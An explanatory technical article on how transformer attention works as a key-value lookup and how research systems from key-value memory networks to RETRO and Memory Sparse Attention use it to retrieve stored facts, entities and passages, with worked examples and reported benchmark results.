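# Attention as a way for transformers to retrieve external structured knowledge

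## How does attention look things up?

A transformer is a type of neural network for processing text, and nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer learns many facts in training, but these are spread across billions of numerical weights, so any one fact is hard to find and even harder to correct. One response is to keep facts in a separate store that people can edit, and to let the model search it with *attention*, the operation transformers already use to relate the words of a text to one another. Attention is an unusual kind of lookup that compares one vector (a list of numbers) with many others and returns a blend of the contents attached to the closest matches.

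### From text to vectors

The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an *embedding*, a vector that it learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation system whose embeddings had 512 numbers each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer contains an *attention layer*, which moves information from one token to another, and a *feed-forward layer*, which works on each token's vector separately. In the original design, the feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero and multiplies by a second matrix.

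Both parts add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A fact that attention fetches from a store can affect the answer only through what attention adds to this stream.

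### One lookup by hand

For each token, an attention layer multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The layer compares queries with keys and returns values. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, liken keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find the page on a subject but doesn't contain the page's content. Because separate matrices produce keys and values, training can shape the keys to tell entries apart and the values to carry content.

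For one query $q$, with the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and the values as the rows of $V$, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $qK^{\top}$ is a list of dot products, one per key: multiply the query and the key position by position and add up the results. The *softmax* function turns the resulting scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into positive weights that add up to one, by the rule $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$.

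Take a store of three facts and the question "Where was Darwin born?" Suppose that keys have four positions, which stand for Darwin, Curie, "born in" and "field", and that the question produces the query (3, 0, 1, 0). (In a real model no single position has so tidy a meaning.)

| Stored fact | Key | Dot product | Score (divided by √4) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, born in, United Kingdom | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.94 | (10, 0) |
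| Curie, born in, Poland | (0, 2, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | (0, 10) |
| Curie, field, chemistry | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | (−10, 0) |

The exponentials of 4, 1 and 0 are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives the weights in the table, which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding. The layer then returns the weighted average of the values, 0.936 × (10, 0) + 0.047 × (0, 10) + 0.017 × (−10, 0), or about (9.2, 0.5). This is close to the vector for the United Kingdom but differs from it because the average also includes the vectors for Poland and chemistry.

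Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps longer keys from producing larger scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push the softmax into a region where the gradient, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters, is almost zero. Without the division, the Darwin fact above would get 99.7% of the weight. A model runs several of these lookups in parallel, in *heads* that each have their own matrices. The first transformer had eight heads per attention layer, each with keys of 64 numbers.

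### Soft lookup, exact lookup and top-k

An ordinary database returns exactly "United Kingdom" for the key (Darwin, born in), and nothing for a key it does not hold. The softmax instead gives every entry some weight, and the weights add up to one even when no entry fits. If all three scores had been 0, each fact would have received a third of the weight and the layer would have returned (0, 3.3), which corresponds to no fact in the store. The small weights on entries that don't match also matter more as the store grows, since thousands of them can add up.

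Soft lookup tolerates inexact matches. A question in unfamiliar wording still produces a query near the right key. Because the weights change smoothly with the scores, training can also improve the keys and queries in small steps. Gershman and colleagues note that without noise, the ideal rule would be to return only the value of the best match. With noise, a slight disturbance can swap the order of two close scores, causing that rule to return only the wrong value.

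Search systems for large collections of vectors usually use *top-k retrieval*, which keeps the k highest-scoring entries and ignores the rest. With k = 1, the Darwin question returns exactly (10, 0). With k = 2 and a softmax over the two remaining entries, it returns about (9.5, 0.5). *LOOKAT* (2026), which presents a method for compressing stored keys, compares attention with these systems and says that both compute the dot product of a query with every key, differing only in whether they then apply softmax or top-k. It also argues that both depend on the ranking of the scores and not on their exact values. This is true of which entries top-k selects, but attention also depends on the exact values. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have the same ranking as 4, 1 and 0, but they give the first fact a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.94, so the returned average contains much more of Poland.

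### Where the keys and values come from

In *self-attention*, the queries, keys and values all come from the text the model is processing. Models that generate text add a mask that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *cross-attention*, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another. The first transformer used it to translate English into German. The half of the network that wrote the German sentence produced the queries, and the keys and values came from the English sentence.

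Self-attention also creates something very much like a store. To produce the next token, the model needs only the newest token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows. So implementations keep past keys and values in a *KV cache* and discard past queries. The cache saves a great deal of computation but uses a lot of memory. For the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2, *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) gives its size as about 64 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens, or about half a megabyte per token.

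Attention can use any keys and values of the right size, whether or not they come from text, and designs for external knowledge rely on this. Some read the stored facts in a separate cross-attention step. Others use rectangular attention, which puts stored facts and prompt tokens into one softmax. Facts stored as keys and values can also be easier to edit than an ordinary cache. In a cache, each token's key and value depend on the tokens before it, so changing an early word means recomputing what follows. If each fact's vectors are computed separately, one fact can be changed without recomputing the others.

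### Facts as keys and values

Such facts are usually written as *triples*, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Darwin, born in, United Kingdom). Triples are the core of W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the latest version of a web standard for this kind of data, where the relation is called a "predicate". A *knowledge base* is a collection of facts in a fixed format, here triples. The survey *Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reserves the term *knowledge graph* for the same collection seen as a network, with entities as nodes and relations as arrows between them. Two triples that mention the United Kingdom share a node, so a program can follow the arrows from Darwin to the United Kingdom and then to its capital.

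A question typically names a triple's subject and relation and asks for its object, so the subject and relation go into the key and the object goes into the value. *KBLAM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024), a system that adds a knowledge base to an already trained language model, does this. It feeds a phrase such as "the birthplace of Darwin" to a sentence encoder (a network that turns a piece of text into one vector) to get the key, and feeds it "United Kingdom" to get the value. Small trained matrices then convert both vectors to the form that each attention layer uses.

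Splitting each triple into a key and a value makes some lookups harder. "Who was born in the United Kingdom?" has no good key to match because the country appears only in the value, so someone would have to store the fact again in reverse. Repeated keys are also a problem. Marie Curie worked in both physics and chemistry, which makes two triples with the same subject and relation. Their keys are identical, so every query gives them equal weight, and attention returns the midpoint between the two values. Entries also no longer share nodes. The United Kingdom is a value in one entry and part of a key in another, with a different vector in each, so getting from Darwin to London takes a second lookup, with a query built from the result of the first.

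### Knowledge inside and outside the weights

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it learned in training and holds in its weights. Part of it may be stored in the feed-forward layers, whose arithmetic is nearly the same as an attention lookup. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats the first matrix in such a layer as keys and the second as values, with no softmax between them, so the weights on the values need not add up to one. It conjectures that each key responds to some pattern in the text and that the matching value favors the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. If so, a transformer already contains a large key-value store, though its entries were learned in training and have no labels.

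An *external memory* is a store outside the weights that people can change without retraining the model. The best-known way to use outside knowledge is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which keeps its store as searchable text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages and computed a vector for each. Their system turns a question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with it (5 or 10 passages in training), and joins the text of each passage to the question before a language model writes the answer. Present-day systems commonly put the retrieved passages together in one prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes some in which the model itself decides when to search and what to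 search for. In all of these systems, the search happens outside the transformer's attention layers and returns text.

Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Capsules*, argue that supplying retrieved facts as text in the prompt puts them at a structural disadvantage, since the model must first encode the text, which then competes with everything else in the prompt. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, because once the model has processed a passage, it too is stored as keys and values in the cache, which enter the same softmax as any other entry. However, a 100-word passage adds at least a hundred or so entries in each attention layer, while a triple can take up just one.

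The reasons for keeping knowledge outside the weights are much the same whether it is supplied as text or as vectors. Some of it was never in the training data, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news, which are examples Tang and colleagues give. Further training on such material requires access to the weights, costs more as the material grows and can damage the model's existing abilities. Another reason is that external knowledge can be updated without retraining the model, which Lewis and colleagues tested directly. They built one index from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another from December 2018, listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates, and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With the index from the matching year, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the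 index from the other year, the figures fell to 12% and 4%.

The other common argument for external knowledge, that people can inspect it, depends on how the knowledge is stored. Lewis and colleagues stress that people can read and rewrite their store because it is raw text. People can't do this with a store of vectors by itself, so Ju and colleagues keep a readable copy of every triple, with a pointer to the sentence it came from. External knowledge also takes storage and computation each time the model runs. For that reason, *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains retrieved knowledge back into a small parametric memory.

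### Found, delivered, used

When a model with an external memory gives a wrong answer, attention may have missed the right entry, the entry's content may not have reached the model, or the answer may not have depended on that content. Any of these faults can also be present when the answer is right.

Finding is the easiest of these to measure. Wang and colleagues rank the stored triples by their attention weight in the 15th of their model's 32 layers, averaged over all heads. They then count how often the correct triple ranks first or in the top five.

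However, a head can put nearly all its weight on the right entry and still return a poor copy of the content. Elhage and colleagues show that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a poor copy in their own design, where a value has a fixed length however long the original text was. They write that this is acceptable for the gist of a description but a problem for exact names and numbers.

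Even faithful content may not affect the answer, because the model may already have the answer stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The model's dependence on retrieved passages can also change within a sentence. When the same system wrote about Hemingway, one passage had a strong influence at the word "Sun", and then the influence of the passages evened out. The underlying language model could complete the title *The Sun Also Rises* from "The Sun" alone. Darwin's birthplace would be a bad test of whether a model uses retrieved content, since almost any language model can give it without retrieval. A better test, like the one with the two Wikipedia indexes, keeps the question and the weights fixed, changes the stored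 fact, and checks whether the answer changes with it.

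## How were entities and facts first stored for a transformer to attend to?

Storing facts with separate keys and values predates the transformer by a year. Earlier memory networks used one vector per entry, both to match it with a question and to supply its content. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) split that vector in two, so that the key could resemble the question and the value could resemble the answer. For the triple (Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott), the key held the film and the relation, and the value held the director. They also stored every triple in reverse, so that the network could answer "What did Ridley Scott direct?"

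Their network first used a word index to pick out entries whose keys shared a reasonably rare word with the question. It scored those keys with a softmax over dot products and returned the weighted average $o$ of the values. Then it added $o$ to the query $q$, multiplied the sum by a learned matrix to get a new query, $q_2 = R_1(q+o)$, and searched again with $q_2$. After a fixed number of rounds, it compared the last query with every possible answer and chose the best match.

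Miller and colleagues tested the key-value network on roughly 100,000 film questions they had written, supplying the same knowledge in several forms. With curated triples, the network answered 93.9% correctly, against 78.5% for a memory network that stored each whole triple as one vector. With Wikipedia pages instead of triples, the two networks scored 76.2% and 69.9%. With triples that software had extracted from those pages, the key-value network scored 68.3%, and only 56% of the extracted subject-object pairs matched the curated ones. Separating keys from values helped with every source, but the quality of the stored knowledge mattered more.

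### A vector for each entity

The first stores inside transformers held entities rather than facts. In *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2019) added a component between the 10th and 11th of the 12 layers of BERT, a Google transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. One version of their system, KnowBERT, draws on about 470,000 vectors computed in advance from Wikipedia descriptions. A second uses WordNet, a database of word senses, and a third uses both.

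A rule-based selector marks phrases that might name an entity and lists up to 30 candidates for each. For "Darwin", these might include the naturalist and the Australian city. An *entity linker* then decides which entity each phrase refers to. It first lets the marked phrases attend to one another, so that "Beagle" in the same sentence can raise the naturalist's score. It then scores each candidate by combining a dot product with the candidate's prior probability. The linker discards low scores, applies a softmax to the rest and adds the weighted average of the entity vectors to the phrase's vector. If no candidate scores high enough, it adds a special NULL vector instead.

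In the next step, *word-to-entity attention*, every word in the text supplies a query, and the enriched phrase vectors supply the keys and values, so a word far from "Darwin" can still receive information about him. The linker processes only the short candidate lists, so the running time does not grow with the size of the store. The Wikipedia version was 8% slower than BERT.

To test recall of facts, Peters and colleagues turned 90,000 triples into sentences such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler" and hid one of the two entities. They scored each model by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the right answer in the model's list of guesses. BERT scored 0.09, KnowBERT with Wikipedia scored 0.26, and KnowBERT with both Wikipedia and WordNet scored 0.31. A version of BERT three times as large as the first scored only 0.11.

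Gains on more general tasks are weaker evidence that such a model uses its stored facts. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) tested methods from the same family as KnowBERT by replacing the facts matched to each text with random ones. Most of the methods performed about as well as before, and sometimes better.

*Entities as Experts* (Févry et al., 2020) dropped both the candidate lists and the precomputed vectors. Its model has a table of one million entity vectors, each with 256 numbers, which it learns from Wikipedia along with its other weights. After the fourth layer, the model joins the vectors of a mention's first and last tokens and converts the result into a query. It compares this query with the whole table, keeps the 100 best matches and adds their weighted average to the text's vectors at the mention. Each entity vector serves as both key and value, as in the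 older memory networks.

Wikipedia's hyperlinks supplied the correct entity for 12% of mentions in training, and the memory layer helped little without these labels. When Févry and colleagues trained the table without them, accuracy at filling in hidden words of linked mentions fell from 56.9% to 46.9%, close to the 45.0% of a model with no memory layer. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the full model answered 43.2% correctly, compared with 37.7% without the memory layer.

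One of the model's mistakes is better evidence that it used what it retrieved. When asked which early aviator flew a plane named "Jason", it retrieved the vector for Jason of Greek mythology and answered Icarus. The wrong entry had changed the answer as one would expect, to a figure from Greek mythology who flew.

The table has no entries for dates, does poorly on entities that appeared fewer than a hundred times in training, and cannot represent an entity outside the original million. It also blends everything about Darwin into one vector, so nobody can correct his birthplace without altering the rest.

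### Darwin's birthplace, step by step

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) kept this entity table and added a second memory for facts. The fact memory holds 1.54 million triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, or 3.08 million counting reversed copies. Each fact's vectors are built from the vectors of its entities and relation, so a new fact about known entities needs no training. The model answers "Where was Charles Darwin born?" as follows.

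1. It appends a mask token, which stands for the missing answer, to the question. The entity memory adds Darwin's vector at his name.

2. After the last transformer layer, the model converts the vectors at the mask into a query $v$.

3. Each key comes from a subject vector $s$ and a relation vector $r$, joined end to end and multiplied by a learned matrix: $a = W_a^{\top}[s;r]$. One of these keys stands for (Charles Darwin, born in).

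4. The model takes the dot product of $v$ with every key and keeps the top k. Verga and colleagues used k = 1, so only the Darwin key survives.

5. The value is the set of all objects that share this subject and relation, here just {United Kingdom}. A second query $z$ weights the members of the set:
$$b=\sum_i \alpha_i o_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{o_i\cdot z}}{\sum_l e^{o_l\cdot z}}$$
With one member, $\alpha = 1$ and $b$ is the entity vector for the United Kingdom. If k were larger, another softmax, over the key scores, would combine the sets into one vector $f$. With k = 1, $f = b$.

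6. The model mixes $f$ with $c$, its own vector for the answer, which it computes without the fact memory:
$$q=\lambda c+(1-\lambda)f$$
It answers with the entity whose vector has the highest dot product with $q$.

The fifth step handles repeated keys. Marie Curie's two fields, physics and chemistry, are stored as one set under a single key, and the second query can give more weight to whichever one suits the question.

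To handle missing facts, the memory contains a special "null" fact with an empty object set. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is the probability that the lookup assigns to this fact. In training, null is the correct choice whenever no stored fact connects an entity in the passage to the hidden answer, so the softmax can put its weight there instead of on an irrelevant fact. When $\lambda$ is near 1, the model ignores the memory and answers from $c$.

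However, each side's influence on the answer depends on the lengths of $c$ and $f$ as well as on $\lambda$. Suppose someone changes Darwin's stored birthplace to France and, for simplicity, that the entity vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the memory adds 0.9 to France's score. If $c$ points toward the United Kingdom and has length 12, it adds 1.2 to the United Kingdom's score, so the model still gives the old answer even though the lookup was right and $\lambda$ was low.

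Training minimizes the plain sum of four losses:

- The *entity access loss* penalizes the model for attending to the wrong entity vector at a mention, midway through the network.
- The *context entity loss* penalizes it for misidentifying the entities named in the passage, at the end of the network.
- The *fact loss* penalizes it for retrieving the wrong subject and relation, or for failing to choose null when nothing fits.
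- The *answer loss* penalizes it for predicting the wrong entity at the mask.

When the team later trained the model on questions, they used only the last two and left the entity and relation vectors fixed.

For each of the 85.58 million training examples, a key counted as correct if its subject appeared in the passage and its object set contained the hidden entity. Nobody labeled which fact was the right one, so for a sentence about Darwin's birth in the United Kingdom, a stored fact about his citizenship would also have counted, because it has the same object. Training on these labels teaches the model to find the right object more reliably than the right relation.

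### Adding facts and replacing them

Verga and colleagues tested whether the model retrieved facts from its memory or repeated answers it had learned in training. In FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, 75% of the test answers were also answers to training questions, so they dropped the overlapping training questions. For each remaining pair of question entity and answer entity, they removed every Wikipedia passage that mentioned both and every triple that linked them. They then put the triples back at test time without changing the model's weights. They did the same with WebQuestionsSP, a smaller set of questions.

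| What the model had | FreebaseQA | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts hidden | 38.7% | 32.3% |
| Facts injected at test time | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Full knowledge throughout | 56.5% | 40.7% |

Injection recovered 9.3 of the 17.8 points lost on FreebaseQA and 6.9 of the 8.4 lost on WebQuestionsSP. Full recovery was unlikely because the model with full knowledge had also been trained on the Wikipedia passages, and because stored triples could answer only 2,440 of the 3,996 FreebaseQA test questions (61%).

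Entities as Experts scored 28.6% on FreebaseQA with the facts hidden, and there is no ready way to inject facts into it. Verga and colleagues describe the two models as close in that condition, but ten points separate them. The fair comparison is therefore between the fact-memory model before and after injection. (Another of their tables gives 48.0% for what appears, from its description, to be the hidden-facts condition. That is probably a slip.)

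Replacing facts was much harder than adding new ones. The team changed the answer to every FreebaseQA test question to a false but plausible one, a similar kind of entity that had appeared with the same type of relation. After they updated the memory to match, the model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. They attribute this to the replacement facts contradicting the model's training text, whereas the injected facts had been new to the model but consistent with that text. Later tests examine such contradictions in much larger models.

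The revised paper, *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021), renamed the system FILM and reported the same injection results, but it now included two versions of the replacement test. In the first, they deleted each old fact and added the new one, and the model answered according to the new fact on 54.5% of questions. In the second, they also deleted every other fact that mentioned the question's entity or the old answer, and the figure rose to 70.3%. Before the update, it was 0.0% in both versions.

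Both versions used the same weights, so the 15.8-point difference must come from the store. A good part of the resistance to new facts therefore came from other stored facts, not from parametric knowledge. The stricter version is hardly practical for editing, because changing Darwin's birthplace to France would require deleting everything else in the memory about Darwin and everything about the United Kingdom.

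Verga and colleagues do not explain why the basic result rose from 30% to 54.5%. One known difference is that in 2020 they chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on unmodified questions, which may have favored a model that relied on what it already knew. In 2021 they trained for a fixed 10,000 steps. The 70.3% is also higher than the 61% of test questions that originally had a stored fact, so this test must have used either fewer questions or newly created facts for the others, and its result can't be compared directly with the injection figures. The safest reading is that the model could follow a contradicting fact fairly often, but how often depended heavily on the training and on what else was in the store.

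Triples also left out a great deal of information. The 2021 model had about a twentieth as many parameters as the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues, counting both systems' memories, yet scored higher on WebQuestionsSP (54.7% to 50.1%). On TriviaQA it scored much lower (29.1% to 56.8%). Verga and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the text systems' access to all of Wikipedia, which contains nearly every TriviaQA answer.

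### From triples to mentions

de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Mention Memory*, tried to get that coverage without giving up attention over vectors. Their system, TOME, has no curated triples. A separate transformer, the mention encoder, reads Wikipedia and produces a key of 128 numbers and a value of 512 for each of about 150 million linked mentions of entities. A sentence about Darwin's birth and another about his voyage give two different entries for Darwin, each reflecting what that passage says about him. No one has to decide in advance which relations exist.

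Each entity mention in a question or claim sends a query to this memory, and a softmax over the best matches (128 in the faster version of the search) returns a weighted average of their values. TOME does this lookup inside the network, so later layers can process the result, whereas Facts as Experts reads its facts only after the last layer. TOME can also search twice. For a claim about Fergie's song "Life Goes On", the first lookup returned a different song of the same name, and the second, which used the results of the first, found the right one.

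Compared with Entities as Experts, accuracy rose from 43.2% to 54.6% on TriviaQA and from 32.5% to 66.0% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions about rare entities. On HoVer, which requires checking claims against several pieces of evidence, it rose from 66.6% to 73.1%. The model received no supervision on which mentions to retrieve for these tasks.

TOME could also use entities that had been missing from its memory throughout training. De Jong and colleagues removed all mentions of certain answers, trained the model, and restored the mentions for the test. It answered 17.6% of the affected TriviaQA questions correctly, about the same as the 17.4% for a model that had the mentions throughout training. Both figures are low because these answers tend to be rare entities.

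With TOME, users can no longer edit a fact in one place. Darwin's birthplace, for example, may influence dozens of entries, and changing it means finding and rewriting all the passages they came from. Users can still trace an entry to its passage, but no entry consists of a subject, relation and object.

TOME also never learned to use its memory if training started from random weights, or even from BERT. The team's explanation is that the model learns to retrieve useful entries only if it already uses what it retrieves, and learns to use retrieved entries only if they are already useful. So they first trained the encoder and the reader together on a small memory, built from related passages in the same training batch, and then switched to the large one. Even with a reduced memory of 38 million entries, exact search took 79% of the second stage's training time. Approximate search cut that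 to 22%.

Systems that read text still scored higher on some tasks. Fusion-in-Decoder, which encodes 100 retrieved passages for each question, reached 65.0% on TriviaQA, whereas TOME processed each question in a single pass.

### Why these designs gave way

The main problem was that each memory was tied to the transformer it was trained with. Except for KnowBERT, which started from a pretrained BERT, these systems needed long training in which the transformer and its memory adapted to each other. Switching to a better transformer meant repeating that training, and Verga and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train.

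They also answered by picking an entity from a list, which works for "Where was Darwin born?" but not for a question that calls for a date or an explanation. *A Unified Encoder-Decoder Framework with Entity Memory* (2022) partly removed this limit by connecting an entity memory to a model that generates text. But the memory helped only when a text mentioned enough entities, and a memory built from Wikipedia lacked much of the terminology of fields such as biomedicine.

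Fixed lists have been hard to eliminate completely. *KARLA* (2026), which connects language models to a knowledge base, can handle new entities, but it represents each relation by a special token whose vector it learns in training, so a new kind of relation requires more training.

Mention encodings didn't need the list of relations, but they were computed before the question was known, so they could leave out the detail that mattered. *Pre-computed memory or on-the-fly encoding?* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy et al., 2023), which shares some authors with TOME, calls the resulting loss of quality severe. It proposes computing most of a passage's encoding beforehand and finishing it once the question arrives. This method beat a purely precomputed memory on several question-answering tasks and used much less compute than Fusion-in-Decoder.

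Other approaches added a memory to an existing language model without changing its weights, for example by turning triples into knowledge tokens for its attention layers. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) adds a memory to a frozen model with four billion weights through 11 small adapters, and removing them restores the original model exactly. This avoids retraining the whole model, but the same difficulty arose as in TOME. When an adapter was simply trained to insert the retrieved content, the model did not use it.

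## How can a transformer attend to stored passages of text?

A stored passage can hold the dates, reasons and qualifications that a triple leaves out, but it takes up much more room. If all the retrieved passages go into one prompt, every token attends to every earlier token, so doubling the number of passages roughly quadruples the comparisons. Several designs avoid this by processing each passage separately and then attending to the results. In the newest of these designs, the model also selects the passages.

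### Three early designs

*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder. Like the first transformer, it has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. A separate search system finds 100 passages, and the encoder processes each one separately, together with the question, so tokens in one passage never attend to tokens in another. The decoder's cross-attention then uses the encoded tokens of all 100 passages as one set of keys and values, with a single softmax over them. With passages of 250 tokens, each encoder head compares 100 × 250² pairs of tokens, or 6.25 million. Encoding the same 25,000 tokens as a single text would need 625 million comparisons.

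The larger of their two models answered 51.4% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for Lewis and colleagues' RAG system. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) treats this as evidence that such models can combine information from many documents.

Fusion-in-Decoder searches once, before it starts writing. *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, which searches repeatedly as the text continues. RETRO divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and looks for similar chunks in a database of up to two trillion tokens. Suppose RETRO is writing a short biography of Darwin and has just finished a chunk about his parents.

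1. A frozen copy of BERT turns the finished chunk into one vector.

2. A search system compares this vector with those of the chunks in the database and returns the closest, say two. One comes from a biography and also concerns Darwin's parents.

3. The database supplies each match together with the 64 tokens that followed it in its source. In the biography, those tokens include Darwin's birth in Shrewsbury.

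4. A small encoder reads each extract of 128 tokens. It also attends to the chunk that RETRO has just written, which helps it pick out what is relevant.

5. As RETRO writes the next chunk, each token sends a query to the 256 encoded tokens. This *chunked cross-attention* adds the weighted average of their values to the residual stream, where it can raise the probability of "Shrewsbury".

6. When that chunk is complete, RETRO searches with it, and the chunk after it reads the new matches.

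The model uses the matches for one chunk when processing the next chunk, because the search uses all 64 tokens. If the tenth token could attend to the matches during training, they would leak information about the eleventh, which the model is supposed to predict. Only the last token of a chunk may attend to that chunk's own matches, since it can already attend to all 64 tokens.

With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, about as well as GPT-3 did with 175 billion. Borgeaud and colleagues trained their main models from scratch. Freezing pretrained language models and training only the new cross-attention and the small encoder worked almost as well.

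*Memorizing Transformers*, by Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), does without a separate search system. The model reads a long document in pieces, and one attention layer near the top saves the keys and values of everything it has read. For each later query, each head in that layer finds the 32 saved keys that match best and applies a softmax to them alone. The same head also attends to the nearby text as usual. It then mixes the two results:

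$$o = g\,o_{\text{memory}} + (1-g)\,o_{\text{nearby}}$$

The gate $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. It stays the same for every query, so a head can't turn the memory down when the search has found nothing useful. (In Facts as Experts, by contrast, the mixing weight depended on the result of the lookup.)

Predictions kept improving as the memory grew to 262,000 tokens. With a memory of about 8,000 tokens, the model matched an ordinary transformer with five times as many weights. On code and mathematics, it could use functions and theorems defined earlier in the document. However, the memory held only earlier parts of the same document, so these results are little evidence of how well the model would search a large library where most of the text is irrelevant to the question.

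### Adding passages to a frozen model

DecoupledRAG, which Dong and colleagues published in 2025, adds cross-attention over retrieved passages to a frozen language model. It reuses the model's own query, key and value matrices, so there is no need to learn new ones. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMem*, adapted the design for their own memory system, and their version shows how little remains to be trained. A separate retriever picks a passage, and the frozen model reads it in a separate pass and saves its vectors $m$ at every layer. When the model answers a question, each layer adds the result of a lookup in $m$ to its usual output $h$:

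$$h' = h + W\,\text{CrossAttn}(h, m), \qquad W = \alpha AB$$

The matrix $W$ controls how much of the result enters the residual stream and in what form. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers, a full matrix would have 16.8 million weights. Writing $W$ as the product of $A$, which has 16 columns, and $B$, which has 16 rows, reduces this to about 131,000 weights per layer and 3 to 7 million for the whole model. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so the addition is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

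Here the passage has its own softmax, which is the main difference from placing it in the prompt. In a shared softmax, passage tokens and prompt tokens split a total weight of one. If the exponentials of the scores add up to 10 for the passage tokens and 90 for the prompt tokens, the passage gets a tenth of the weight. With a separate softmax, the weights on the passage always add up to one, however strongly the prompt tokens match one another. They add up to one even when the passage is irrelevant, so only $W$ can discount it.

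Yu and colleagues point out that Dong and colleagues measured accuracy only with passages that did not conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. Success on such tests doesn't show that the model would follow a passage that contradicts its training.

### Memory Sparse Attention

DecoupledRAG still depends on an outside retriever, which ranks passages by its own measure of similarity rather than by how much they would help the model answer. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves the choice of passages into the attention layers. Its system, Memory Sparse Attention, is built on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights.

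The model first processes each document by itself. In each layer of the upper half, it computes the usual keys and values, plus a second set of keys, called *routing keys*, used only for selection. It then averages all three over chunks of 64 tokens, so a document of 640 tokens becomes ten entries per head. Chen and colleagues leave out the lower half of the layers because they found that the vectors there don't yet capture enough meaning for retrieval.

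A question produces a routing query for each of its tokens. The score of document $i$ is

$$s_i=\max_{j}\,\max_{t}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{h}\,\cos\!\left(q_{t,h},\,\bar{k}_{ij,h}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the document's chunks, $t$ over the tokens of the question and $h$ over the heads. The cosine is a dot product that ignores the lengths of the vectors. Because of the two maximums, a document scores well if any one of its chunks closely matches any one token of the question. The layer loads the averaged keys and values of the 16 best documents and places them before the question's own, under one softmax. For documents of 640 tokens, that adds 160 entries instead of 10,240.

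Position numbers restart at zero in each document, so a model trained on contexts of 64,000 tokens can run on a far larger collection. If the numbering continued from one document to the next, positions in a growing collection would soon exceed any used in training.

An average of 64 values preserves dates and names poorly, so the system doesn't rely on it for the final answer. Instead, the model writes the identifiers of the documents it needs, and the system adds their original text to the question. The model can retrieve more documents before it answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the original text from an earlier version of the model, the average score on four sets of questions fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. Attention over compressed vectors therefore serves mainly as a search method, and the model still gets the details from text in its prompt.

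Chen and colleagues compared MSA with RAG systems on nine question-answering datasets, with text collections ranging from 277,000 to 10 million tokens. Another AI model graded the answers from 0 to 5. MSA averaged 3.76. The best RAG system using the same Qwen3-4B model averaged 3.37, and the best one using a 235-billion-parameter model averaged 3.58.

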